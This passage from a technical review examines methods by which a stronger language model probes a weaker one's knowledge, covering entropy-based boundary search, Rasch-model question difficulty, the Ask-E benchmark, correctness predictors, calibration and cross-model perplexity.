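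ProbeLLM's own results suggest that faulty questions may inflate the error rates it measures. GPT-5.2's average error rate was 32% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions and 46% when the much weaker Llama-3.3-70B wrote them. With the same change of examiner, Gemini-2.5-Flash's rose from 31% to 56%. Huang and colleagues take these results as a sign that the method works with different examiners. But a weaker examiner would be expected to write more faulty questions, and there is no obvious reason why it should be better at finding real gaps.

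Even when the answer key is correct, a wrong answer does not show that the model lacked the fact. Song and colleagues gave GPT-4o 1,000 questions that it had missed, along with the source text, and it answered only 28.6% correctly, close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. They conclude that the model relied on its memory and ignored the text. That may be part of the explanation, but with a score this low, the text may also have often lacked the answer, or something about the questions may have confused the model.

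### Searching without an answer key

Wang and Lu's method, Knowledge Boundary Discovery, uses no answer key, so a faulty key can't distort its results. GLM-4-9B, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, generates questions for three smaller or older models: ChatGLM2-6B, ChatGLM3-6B and LLaMA-7B-Chat. The method measures only the entropy of their replies, not their correctness, and entropy is low when the model being tested is confident.

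Wang and Lu treat this as a problem of acting on incomplete information. The hidden state is whether a question lies inside the examinee's knowledge boundary. The examiner cannot observe it, so it keeps a belief, which it computes from the entropy E of the reply:

P(inside) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(T − E)))

T is a threshold, and β sets how sharply the belief changes around it. Wang and Lu count a question as "inside" if its entropy is 40 or less and "outside" if it is 170 or more. With T = 40 and an illustrative β of 0.1, a question about which treaty ended the Russo-Persian War, with an entropy of 26.63, has a 0.79 probability of being inside. For a question about the challenges facing telemedicine, with an entropy of 205.71, the probability is practically zero.

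Each episode starts with a random question on a topic. For the next question, the examiner usually picks the one with the highest learned value, and occasionally picks one at random. After each reply, it receives a reward equal to the absolute change in entropy, |E_previous − E_current|, adds the reply to its belief and adjusts the value of the question it chose. The episode ends when the entropy falls below the threshold or the examiner runs out of turns. Wang and Lu describe the reward as encouraging lower entropy, but because of the absolute value, a rise from 26 to 206 gives the same reward as a fall from 206 to 26.

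The first test compared entropy with seven other signs of certainty, such as the model's stated confidence, on three existing sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. The scores are percentages of questions handled correctly.

| Question set | Entropy: answerable | Entropy: unanswerable | Entropy: average | Best average of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 61.4 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 61.5 |
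| Sware | 76.7 | 56.5 | 66.6 | 63.0 |
| Infeasible Benchmark | 80.1 | 60.3 | 70.2 | 63.1 |

Entropy had the best average on all three because it caught more unanswerable questions, although it handled fewer answerable ones correctly. The model's own statements of confidence handled at least 95% of answerable questions correctly, but only 16% to 30% of unanswerable ones. However, most of the unanswerable questions in such sets are ones that nobody can answer, or requests that no language model can carry out. Recognising these is a different skill from recognising a fact that the model has not learned.

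Wang and Lu also compared their generated questions with the human-written questions in KUQ. They classified a question as unknown if the examinee's reply contained or resembled a stock expression of uncertainty. The F1 score, which combines how many unknown questions this check catches with how often the questions it flags are in fact unknown, was 0.725 on the generated questions and 0.732 on KUQ for LLaMA-7B-Chat. It was 0.507 and 0.484 for ChatGLM3-6B, and 0.431 and 0.449 for ChatGLM2-6B. The generated questions therefore draw out admissions of uncertainty about as reliably as human ones, though Wang and Lu did not check whether the confident answers were true.

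### Three assumptions behind the entropy search

The most important assumption is that low entropy goes with correct answers. It fails when a model is confident and wrong. In Song and colleagues' search, GPT-4o failed to identify who painted a 1923 portrait of the poet Tristan Tzara. The answer is Robert Delaunay, but GPT-4o named Marcel Janco and added a fluent account of his role in Dada, the art movement that he and Tzara helped to found. Janco and Tzara are so strongly associated that a model could easily produce Janco's name with high probability and low entropy. Knowledge Boundary Discovery would then classify the question as one the model can answer. Asking again wouldn't help if the same name came back each time. Only an answer key can expose this kind of error, which does users the most harm.

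Entropy can also be high for reasons other than ignorance. The entropy of a single choice among V words is at most log₂ V, so a value of 26 would require a vocabulary of at least 67 million words. The reported values are therefore almost certainly totals over all the words of a reply, although the published formula covers only one choice. Length alone then raises the total, which would explain why the "inside" examples ask for a name and the "outside" ones invite an essay.

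It also casts doubt on a comparison with random questioning. The method and human experts both reached replies with an entropy below 40 within 50 rounds, though the experts did so sooner, and random questions never did. But Wang and Lu took the random questions from a science book called *Hundred Thousand Whys*, and "why" questions usually need long answers.

Wang and Lu assume, without testing it, that GLM-4-9B knows more than the models it questions. This assumption matters less here than in most examinations because the examiner never supplies an answer. But the search can cover only subjects the examiner can generate, and an examiner with unreliable knowledge may write questions about events that never happened.

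Finally, the method needs the probability of every word in the vocabulary. Anyone can obtain these probabilities from a model with downloadable weights, but companies that offer models over the internet usually return them for only a few of the most probable words, or not at all. Stochastic error ascent, AutoBencher and ProbeLLM need only the examinee's answers, so they work on any model the examiner can prompt.

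### Starting from what the model does know

Another way to look for gaps is to list what a model knows and see what is missing. In *Probing the Knowledge Boundary*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked models to state everything they could about machine-learning topics. When asked only "What else?", the models soon repeated themselves. When the researchers split a topic into five subfields, split each of those into five more, and questioned the model on every part, Llama-3.1-405B gave about 20 times as many valid statements. They stopped after 15 turns, or earlier if a turn added fewer than three new statements, enlarged the collection by less than 1%, or was more than 90% repeats.

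Yang and colleagues then pooled the statements of three Llama models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The models contributed 27.3%, 36.9% and 39.0% of the pool respectively. Yang and colleagues read this as evidence that larger models know more, but the shares add up to 103%, so hardly any statement came from more than one model. The largest model surely knows much of what the smallest one mentioned, but happened to mention other things. A statement missing from a model's list is therefore only a possible gap in its knowledge, and the examiner still has to turn the statement into a question and ask the model.

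## Setting questions at the right difficulty for a weaker model

An examiner searching for gaps in a weaker model's knowledge looks for questions the model gets wrong. Measuring how much the model knows requires a different mix of questions, because a question that is far too hard reveals as little as one that is far too easy. A stronger model acting as examiner therefore has to judge how hard each question is for the weaker model, and how hard the question is for the examiner is a poor guide.

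### How much one answer reveals

The Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for educational tests, gives each test taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b on the same scale. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A test taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% if the ability is one point higher and 95% if it is three points higher.

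In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) fitted this formula to the answers of 172 language models on 22 existing test sets. Using a single ability score for each model, the formula predicted held-out answers with an AUROC of 0.83. More elaborate versions, which allow for guessing or for some questions separating strong and weak models more sharply than others, did no better.

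The information in an answer measures how much the answer narrows the estimate of ability, θ. In the Rasch model it equals p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. This is the variance of the slope of the answer's log-probability with respect to θ. The slope is y − p, where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a correct answer raises the estimate in proportion to 1 − p, and a wrong one lowers it in proportion to p. If the weaker model was almost certain to answer correctly, a correct answer barely changes the estimate.

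The standard error of the estimated ability is about 1/√I, where I is the total information in the answers. The table shows how many questions it takes to reach a standard error of 0.2, which requires I = 25.

| Chance of a correct answer | Information per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 119 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 156 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 526 |
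| 99% | 0.0099 | 2,525 |

A stronger model needs more than five times as many questions to measure a weaker model's ability when the weaker model gets 95% of them right as it needs for the same precision when the weaker model gets half right. The same is true when the weaker model gets only 5% right. But the difficulty doesn't have to be exact, because any question the weaker model has a 30% to 70% chance of answering correctly gives at least 84% of the maximum information about its ability.

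Multiple-choice questions provide less information about a model's ability because the model can guess. If a model that doesn't know the answer can still guess it a quarter of the time, a question whose difficulty matches the model's ability provides 0.15 units of Fisher information instead of 0.25.

The best questions for testing one model may be useless for another. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) simulated a steadily improving model and found that the most informative questions in HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, changed drastically along the way.

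Adaptive tests deal with this by choosing each question based on earlier answers. The tester picks the most informative question at the current ability estimate, updates the estimate after the reply, and stops once it is precise enough (*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, 2026). In simulations by Truong and colleagues, adaptive selection needed 53% fewer questions on average than random selection to reach the same reliability. Real models may not fit the formula as closely as simulated ones, so the saving could be smaller in practice.

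The method also needs a large stock of questions. On a safety test with more than 5,000 questions, 31 well-chosen ones were enough, but 31 from a much smaller stock were not. An examiner that can write a question of any difficulty would remove this limit.

When questions are matched to a model's ability, the share it answers correctly does not measure the share of facts it knows. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out that the pass rate on questions chosen for how informative they are may differ from the pass rate on the full set. A strong model and a weak one could both score about 50% if each got questions suited to it.

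### Writing a question that only one of two models can solve

Pratt and colleagues built Ask-E to test whether a model can write questions of a chosen difficulty. The model writing the questions, the examiner, succeeds if exactly one of two other models, the solvers, answers its final question correctly. With only one solver, the examiner could always make it pass with a trivial question or fail with an impossible one.

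Each session has four steps:

1. The examiner writes a mathematics problem, and both solvers answer it without any memory of earlier problems.
2. The examiner reads their answers, with a short summary of how each solver reached its own, and writes another problem. There are four of these probing rounds in all.
3. The examiner writes a final problem. It never sees how the solvers do on this one.
4. Both solvers answer the final problem, and a cross-check solver, Gemini 3.1 Pro, supplies the key from three matching solutions.

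In one session, Gemini 3.1 Pro examined Ministral-3-3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, and Qwen3.5-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that is nine times as large. Both solved the first two problems. The third was to count the eight-letter sequences of A, B and C that never contain "AB". Qwen gave the correct answer, 2,584, and Ministral gave 1,393. Both then solved a problem about dice. For its final question, Gemini returned to the one weakness it had found and set the same problem for six-letter sequences of A, B, C and D. Qwen correctly answered 2,911 and Ministral answered 2,397, so the session was a success.

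The benchmark uses 20 solvers, which range from models with 1.5 billion parameters to three of Google's Gemini Flash models. They form 190 pairs, and each examiner had ten sessions with every pair, or 1,900 sessions.

| Examiner | Successful sessions |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 25.2% |

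Gemini 3.1 Pro was both the best examiner and the cross-check solver, which could have biased the results in its favour. Pratt and colleagues therefore regraded every session with Claude Opus 5, and no examiner's rate changed by more than 0.6 percentage points.

Less successful examiners failed mostly because their questions were too easy. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best when one solver was small and the other large, which leaves a wide range of suitable difficulties. It tended to write questions of medium difficulty, which were too easy for two strong solvers and too hard for two weak ones.

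No examiner could come close to 100% on this test. If two solvers each have a chance p of solving a question, the probability that exactly one succeeds is 2p(1 − p), which is twice the question's information in the Rasch model and at most 50%. To exceed 50% with two equally able solvers, the examiner must find a topic on which they differ. A rate of 44.9% is therefore better than it looks, although some successes with closely matched pairs must be luck.

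But luck cannot explain most of the successes. In 853 successful sessions with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the solver that was weaker overall gave the correct answer only 75 times. Among pairs with a clear difference in size, it did so in 9 of 288.

An examiner might also succeed fairly often by always writing questions of the same middling difficulty. To test for this, Pratt and colleagues compared the questions written for a weak pair, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-3-4B, with those for a strong pair, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave both sets to another small model, Qwen3.5-2B, and measured difficulty by its failure rate. The leading examiners wrote much harder questions for the strong pair. The less capable ones wrote questions of about the same difficulty for both pairs, so adjusting the difficulty contributed little to their successes.

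Gemini 3.1 Pro's success depended heavily on the probing rounds. Pratt and colleagues also had it write 50 questions without them, and tried each question on all 190 pairs. Only 16.3% of these attempts succeeded, and in 81.7% the question was too easy. Gemini was told nothing about the solvers, not even their names, so the result does not show how well it would do if it knew which models it was examining.

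Ask-E covers mathematics, not factual recall, and skill at setting questions in one may not carry over to the other. An examiner can make a mathematics problem harder by adding a step or another variable, and the solver's written work shows where it went wrong. A factual question has no such steps, and its difficulty depends largely on what the examinee saw in training. Missing one fact is only weak evidence about whether the examinee knows the next.

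### Asking for a difficulty level

Showing the examiner examples of easy and hard questions does not replace probing. In *Difficulty-Controllable Multiple-Choice Question Generation Using Large Language Models and Direct Preference Optimization*, Tomikawa and Uto (2025) gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, up to 30 example questions at each of three difficulty levels on the Rasch scale and asked it to write new reading-comprehension questions at those levels. They measured the difficulty of the new questions on 77 weaker question-answering systems. For comparison, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on nearly 88,000 questions whose difficulty they had measured on the same systems.

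| Difficulty requested | GPT-4.1 mini with 30 examples per level | Llama-3.1-8B after training |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (easy) | −1.22 | −1.89 |
| 0 (medium) | −1.55 | 0.32 |
| 2 (hard) | −1.21 | 2.18 |

GPT-4.1 mini wrote easy questions regardless of the difficulty requested, while the trained Llama model came close to all three difficulty targets on average. Some of Llama's apparent success may come from questions that are hard because they are faulty. GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, found that 24% of Llama's questions had no correct option or more than one, compared with 9% of questions written by teachers.

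Asking a model to rate the difficulty of existing factual questions also works poorly. In *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B to rate questions from 0 to 100. They split each question set at the median rating and had ten models answer both halves. They compared the halves using Cohen's d, here the difference in average accuracy between the easy and hard halves divided by the typical spread among the ten models. It was 0.46 for TriviaQA but only 0.03 for Natural Questions, where the ratings were almost worthless.

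Mozafari and colleagues got better results by asking Llama for wrong answers instead of a rating. Llama lists up to 20 wrong answers and scores how plausible each one is. The researchers then lower the scores of very popular subjects, convert all the scores into shares that add up to 1, and calculate their entropy. High entropy means that many wrong answers are about equally plausible, which they take as a sign that the question is hard. Cohen's d rose to 0.94 for Natural Questions and 0.75 for TriviaQA. When Llama did not see the correct answer, the values were 0.63 and 0.66.

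These figures may somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers searched for the settings that gave the best results. The method could also misjudge questions with one very tempting wrong answer. For example, many people say Sydney when asked for the capital of Australia, but if Sydney gets most of the plausibility, the entropy is low and the method rates the question as easy.

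Direct ratings may fail partly because models judge difficulty by appearance. *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026), a study of data science courses, found that a model's labels of easy, medium and hard followed the length of the question, the length of the options and the presence of digits. Length is a bad guide to factual difficulty, since a longer question often contains more clues. In Mozafari and colleagues' tests, the ten models did better on factual questions that a standard readability formula rated harder to read.

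### Difficulty for students and difficulty for models

The largest body of evidence on how well models judge difficulty concerns human students. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models exam questions with the correct answers and asked how hard students would find them. They compared the estimates with results from real students, including more than 300 medical students for each medical question. They also had the models take the exams and used the Rasch model to work out how hard each question was for the models.

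| Exam | Questions | Rank correlation of models' estimates with student difficulty (average) | Rank correlation of model difficulty with student difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

The models' estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with how difficult the questions were for students. Very weak models such as Llama-2-7B, at 0.04, lowered the average, but even the best, GPT-4.1, reached only 0.44. Models that were better at the exams did not always give better estimates, and GPT-5's correlation was 0.34. The estimates clustered at the easy end of the scale and agreed more with one another than with the students' results.

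The last column of the table shows how much students differ from weaker models. For 70.4% of the medical questions that students found hardest, at least 90% of the models answered correctly. An examiner that predicted students' difficulties perfectly would still have little basis for predicting which of these questions a model would miss. Conversely, an examiner that misjudges students might judge other models better.

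*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found a similar difference on a French trivia test. Overall, models' accuracy fell from 0.60 on beginner questions to 0.48 on expert ones, so the human difficulty labels were somewhat informative. But on the six hardest topics for models, their accuracy was close to random guessing at every level, while the accuracy of five French speakers declined gradually as the level rose. A model's familiarity with a topic can matter more than how advanced the question is.

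Li and colleagues also checked whether the models gave higher difficulty ratings to questions they got wrong. The average AUROC was 0.56, barely better than chance. They call this a lack of introspection, but they had given the models the correct answers and asked how hard the questions would be for medical students. A model could predict its own errors well and still rate a question it got wrong as easy for students.

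Being able to answer a question does not mean being able to judge how hard it is for someone with different knowledge. This conclusion also applies to examining weaker models, but measuring the size of the error for them requires tests on models. Results from Tomikawa and Uto and from Mozafari and colleagues suggest that it is large.

### Imitating a model that knows less

The examiner could answer questions as if it were the weaker model and see which ones it misses, instead of estimating their difficulty. Li and colleagues tested a similar idea by telling models to answer as a weak student, and accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's score on the medical exam fell from 94.6% to 93.9%, while GPT-4.1's rose from 89.5% to 90.6%. The prompts gave little description of a weak student and no examples of real mistakes, so more detailed prompts might work better.

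Younger pupils are no easier for models to imitate. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, used reading tests taken by 2,359 Norwegian schoolchildren and compared six models with about half of these children. Those children answered 68.7% of the questions correctly. The models were told to answer like a typical 10- or 11-year-old, and they got between 95.6% and 98.5% right, even though the prompt mentioned that such a student may make mistakes. The newest and most capable models tended to be the least realistic. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the children's than any of the models did.

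*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) uses the term "competence leakage" for this problem, in which a simulated learner shows knowledge or reasoning that its assigned profile rules out. Balog and Bakken reduced it with a system that first extracts a few statements from the text, as a child with limited working memory might, and then answers using only those statements.

Research on role-playing suggests that models often understand the limits of a character's knowledge but do not keep to them. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) gave models scenes containing a fact their character could not have learned, such as the location of a hidden object mentioned in a language the character does not speak. Zhang paired each scene with one containing a different hidden fact to correct for lucky guesses. Eleven models with downloadable weights used the fact 67 percentage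 points more often than guessing would explain when the character could not understand the speech, and 72 points more often when the character could not hear it. Most of these models could correctly state what the character had perceived.

Five of six proprietary models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, rarely used the hidden fact. Strong models can therefore hold back something they know, at least when the prompt marks it as off limits. Whether they do so can depend on the prompt's format. When Zhang changed the format, Gemini 3.1 Pro's use of the hidden fact rose from zero to 21 points. When the prompt left out the fact and included only what the character could observe, the average for the open models fell to zero.

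Zhang's results add only indirect evidence about imitating a weaker model, because the hidden facts were in the prompt, not learned in training. An examiner can't remove a fact from its own training as easily as Zhang removed one from a prompt. Even an examiner that could perfectly ignore chosen facts would need to know which ones the weaker model lacks, which is what the examination is meant to find out. A real model of about the same size and age as the examinee is a better stand-in than a strong model imitating a weaker one.

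### Asking the examiner or measuring the examinee

An examiner's estimate of difficulty is useful for a first draft of the test, and it may be the only estimate available if the examinee can't be run yet. Otherwise, it is better to measure difficulty from the examinee's answers, because a small model takes very little compute to run.

Suppose an examiner writes 60 questions on European history, 20 each that it rates as easy, medium and hard for a small model. The model answers 19 of the easy questions correctly, 15 of the medium and 9 of the hard. The examiner ranked the groups correctly but underestimated the model, so it should write most of its further questions like the hard ones. At a 45% success rate, each hard question provides about 0.25 units of information, compared with 0.0475 for an easy one. With only 20 questions, the 45% figure is uncertain by about 11 percentage points, but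 this matters little because information changes slowly around 50%.

If the model had instead got 12, 13 and 11 right, the labels would be nearly useless for this model. The examiner could then group the questions by subject, since a model's errors tend to cluster by subject. It should also have someone check the missed questions for faults before writing more like them.

This procedure measures the difficulty of a group of questions, because one answer from one examinee is very little evidence of how hard a particular question is. To estimate the difficulty of each question, the examiner needs answers from many models. Truong and colleagues left out any question that fewer than 30 models had answered. Where such records exist, they can also help predict the examinee's answer to a question before anyone asks it.

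## Predicting which questions the model will answer correctly

An examiner can ask only a small fraction of the questions that matter, so a map of what a model knows is useful mainly for predicting how it will answer the rest. The natural test is for the examiner to estimate the probability that the examinee will answer each of a set of new questions correctly, and then ask them. Good predictions rank the questions correctly, which AUROC measures, and their probabilities match how often the examinee answers correctly.

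### Probability calibration

Predictions are calibrated if the examinee correctly answers 70% of the questions that were given a 70% chance of being answered correctly, and likewise for every other probability. In symbols, P(correct | prediction = p) = p for every p.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a set of predictions falls short of this. It sorts them into groups of similar size, such as all those between 80% and 90%, and compares the average prediction in each group with the share of correct answers. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) gives the formula as

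ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

where n_b is the number of predictions in group b, N is the total number, acc(b) is the share of correct answers in the group and conf(b) is its average prediction. Suppose an examiner makes ten predictions, five of 90% and five of 40%.

| Predicted chance | Questions | Correct answers | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.10 |
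| 40% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15, and the AUROC is 0.80. If the examiner had predicted 50% for all ten questions, the ECE would be zero, because the examinee got five of the ten right. But the AUROC would be 0.5, because identical predictions can't separate the questions the examinee got right from the ones it got wrong.

The examiner could also keep its ranking and change the probabilities, replacing 90% with 80% and 40% with 20%. That would reduce the ECE to zero and leave the AUROC at 0.80. This adjustment, called post-hoc calibration, requires some graded answers but no retraining of the predictor.

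Ten questions are far too few for a real test. Even if the examinee had exactly an 80% chance of answering each of five questions correctly, it would get exactly four right only 41% of the time. ECE also depends on how the predictions are grouped. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used ranges of equal width, while *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used groups with equal numbers of predictions, so ECE values from different papers are only roughly comparable.

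### Learning from the examinee's record

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained language models to predict which questions other models, here called target models, answer correctly. They collected each target model's replies to the exam questions in MMLU, and a judge model graded them against the answer key. Each target model had about 10,000 graded replies for training and about 3,500 for testing. The predictor received the target model's name and a question, and was trained to output "yes" if the target model would be correct. Its prediction was the probability it assigned to "yes". The predictor also received the target model's reply in the with-answer condition, but not in the without-answer condition.

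Two large models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, each learned to predict their own results and the other's.

| Predictor | Examinee | Accuracy without answer | AUROC without answer | Accuracy with answer | AUROC with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
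| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |

Without seeing the answers, Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's results with 78.2% accuracy. Xiao and colleagues conclude from this and similar comparisons that a model generally predicts its own correctness no better than another model does.

Accuracy is a poor measure here. Llama answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always predicted "yes" would have done as well as either model. The same is true of Qwen, which answers 83.5% correctly. The AUROC values of 0.747 and 0.753 are more informative, because they show that both models learned to some extent which questions Llama misses, and did so about equally well.

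### Knowing the answer or knowing the record

An examiner that knows the true answer can often predict whether a reply is correct without knowing anything about the examinee. If the examinee says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, an examiner that knows it is Canberra can tell that the reply is wrong. This gives stronger examiners an advantage. Xiao and colleagues trained three sizes of Google's Gemma3 to judge replies from the smallest, which has 4 billion parameters. The 4-billion model judged its own replies correctly 68.7% of the time, compared with 81.7% for the 12-billion model and 83.1% for the 27-billion model.

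An examiner can also predict from the examinee's record. If the examinee has missed most questions on contract law, it will probably miss the next one, and the examiner can predict this without knowing the answer.

The without-answer condition separates these two routes, because knowing that Australia's capital is Canberra helps an examiner little if it has not seen the reply. Qwen, the stronger of the two large models, predicted Llama's results better than Llama did by 0.087 AUROC when both saw the answers, but by only 0.006 when neither did. The with-answer condition is closer to grading without an answer key, so only the without-answer results are relevant to predictions about questions that have not yet been asked.

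The paper's best results come from the with-answer condition, which matters for interpreting them. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on the combined records of eight models. It averaged 82.9% accuracy across those eight, compared with 80.7% for predictors each trained on a single model's record. The table shows some individual results, including two for examinees whose records were not in the training data.

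| Examinee | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | AUROC after training on this examinee alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 82.0% | 0.890 | 0.023 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-8B (itself) | 83.4% | 0.867 | 0.021 | 0.835 |
| Gemma3-27B | 83.6% | 0.865 | 0.029 | 0.811 |
| Phi-3-mini (new) | 80.0% | 0.876 | 0.017 | 0.853 |
| Qwen3-32B (new) | 87.1% | 0.877 | 0.029 | 0.876 |

A small model made these predictions about much larger models, and they are well calibrated. For Llama3-70B the AUROC was 0.849, whereas asking the untrained Llama3-70B whether its own replies were correct gave 0.584.

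Much of what Qwen3-8B learned applies to language models in general. In a version that was given only the letter the examinee had chosen, removing the examinee's name lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. Including that letter raised accuracy by about seven points compared with the question alone, so the predictions relied heavily on knowledge of the right answers. Without an answer, training on eight records instead of one still helped, but only by about two points.

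An earlier attempt to learn from the record alone was less successful. Song and colleagues trained a small model on GPT-4o's errors, hoping to extend their search cheaply, but it was right less than 70% of the time. It learned from only one model's errors, and it judged whole paragraphs instead of questions.

When other models have already answered a question, their results predict the model's success better than the question's text does. *FailureScope* (2026) predicted the failures of 17 models from other models' records. Using the record of the most similar model gave an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote. A version that used several similar models scored at least 0.947 on recent commercial models but did no better than chance on Yi-34B, an older model with few recorded results. Some of the commercial models were close relatives, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which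 probably made them easier to predict. A newly written question has no such record, but an examiner can create one by giving the question to a few models similar to the one being tested.

### Moving to new subjects

A predictor trained on one set of questions may not work as well on another. Xiao and colleagues tested the MMLU-trained version of Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA. It ranked the replies as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.895. But its calibration was worse, with an ECE of 0.105 against 0.023, and its accuracy was slightly lower, at 82.8% against 84.4%.

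The ranking had carried over and only the probabilities were inaccurate, a fault that post-hoc calibration can repair. Xiao and colleagues adjusted the predictions using 5% of the TriviaQA data, about 700 graded replies, which raised accuracy to 84.4% and lowered the ECE to 0.031.

The repair may be harder for questions the examinee has not yet been asked. The predictor in this test saw the examinee's replies, and knowing the right answers helps it judge replies to trivia as much as replies to exam questions. Kadavath and colleagues tested transfer without replies by training a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model on TriviaQA to predict whether it would know the answer to a question. The AUROC was 0.864 on other trivia questions and 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.624 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and 0.606 on LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a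 passage.

Post-hoc calibration can't fix a bad ranking, but more varied training data can help. When Kadavath and colleagues added arithmetic, LAMBADA and programming problems to the training data, the AUROC on GSM8K rose to 0.752, even though the model had still not trained on GSM8K. To predict which medical questions a model will answer correctly, an examiner should therefore grade some of its medical answers and check the ranking on them before adjusting the probabilities.

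### Disagreement between models

All these predictors need graded answers to learn from. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, describe a method that doesn't. The examinee answers a question, and a second model reads the question and the answer. The method then calculates how surprising the answer was to the second model:

CMP = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p_t)

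CMP stands for cross-model perplexity, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and p_t is the probability the second model gave token t after reading everything before it. For a one-token answer, a probability of 0.8 gives a CMP of 1.25 and a probability of 0.02 gives 50. A high value suggests an error. In one example, Llama-3-8B said the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, but the correct year is 1941. Qwen2.5-7B gave 1942 a low probability.

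The method needs the examiner's probabilities but only the text of the examinee's answer. Researchers can therefore use an examiner with downloadable weights to test a commercial model that returns only text.

Gorbett and Jana compared CMP with the entropy of the examinee's own probabilities. On MMLU, CMP detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.727, compared with 0.595 for entropy. CMP is most useful when the examinee is confidently wrong. With OLMo-7B as the examinee and Llama-3-8B as the reader, average CMP was 154 times as high when only OLMo was wrong as when both models were right, while OLMo's own entropy hardly changed.

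The advantage was smaller on GSM8K, where the AUROC was 0.623 for CMP and 0.584 for entropy. Entropy did better on TriviaQA questions without a supporting document, at 0.779 against 0.750 for CMP. CMP can penalise an open-ended answer for its wording, because the reading model also gives a low probability to a correct answer in an unexpected form.

A simpler method is to have the second model answer the question too and check whether the two answers match. On pairs of models that differed in accuracy by more than five points, this gave an AUROC of 0.756 on MMLU and 0.898 on GSM8K, compared with 0.749 and 0.623 for CMP. It takes more compute because the second model has to write an answer, but the difference is small for short factual questions.

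Neither method can catch an error that both models make. For example, an examiner that associated Tristan Tzara with Marcel Janco as strongly as GPT-4o did would have no reason to flag GPT-4o's wrong answer about the portrait. This problem grows if different models' errors become more alike.

Gorbett and Jana report that the method did worse than guessing on TriviaQA when Mistral-7B was the examinee and Qwen2.5-7B the reader. Its AUROC was 0.42, while Mistral's own entropy reached 0.847. They attribute the failure to the two models having similar gaps in knowledge or nearly equal accuracy. That may not be the whole explanation, because perplexity calculated from Mistral's own probabilities did even worse, at 0.30. Something about the form of Mistral's answers may have made both measures unreliable.

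On MMLU, the choice of second model matters more than its size. Pairs of similar-sized models from different families did at least as well as pairs with a large gap in ability, and OLMo-7B paired with Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.896. On TriviaQA, however, a more accurate second model helped. The experiments did not test a second model less accurate than its examinee.

### Does a model know something about itself that others cannot?

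A model might have information about its own knowledge that an outsider can't get from the same questions and records. Researchers call this privileged self-knowledge or privileged access. If models had much of it, the stronger model should ask the weaker one to predict which questions it will answer correctly.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) provides the most extensive evidence, besides Xiao and colleagues' results, against the idea that models have special knowledge of their own abilities. Blandfort and Pawar tested 12 model configurations, including recent commercial models, on nine evaluations. Most of these concern behaviour, such as giving in when a user objects to a correct answer, but one measures capability across subjects. Even when a model saw the exact questions, its predictions of its own success had a correlation of only 0.43 with its results. The correlation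 was 0.62 for the average of other models' predictions about themselves, and 0.83 for those models' actual results. Self-knowledge could also add little, because only about 4% of the reliable variation between subjects was particular to one model.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions some of the earlier evidence that models can introspect. In one type of experiment, models had predicted labels derived from their own internal states. Classifiers that saw only the input text did just as well, so success didn't require access to those states.

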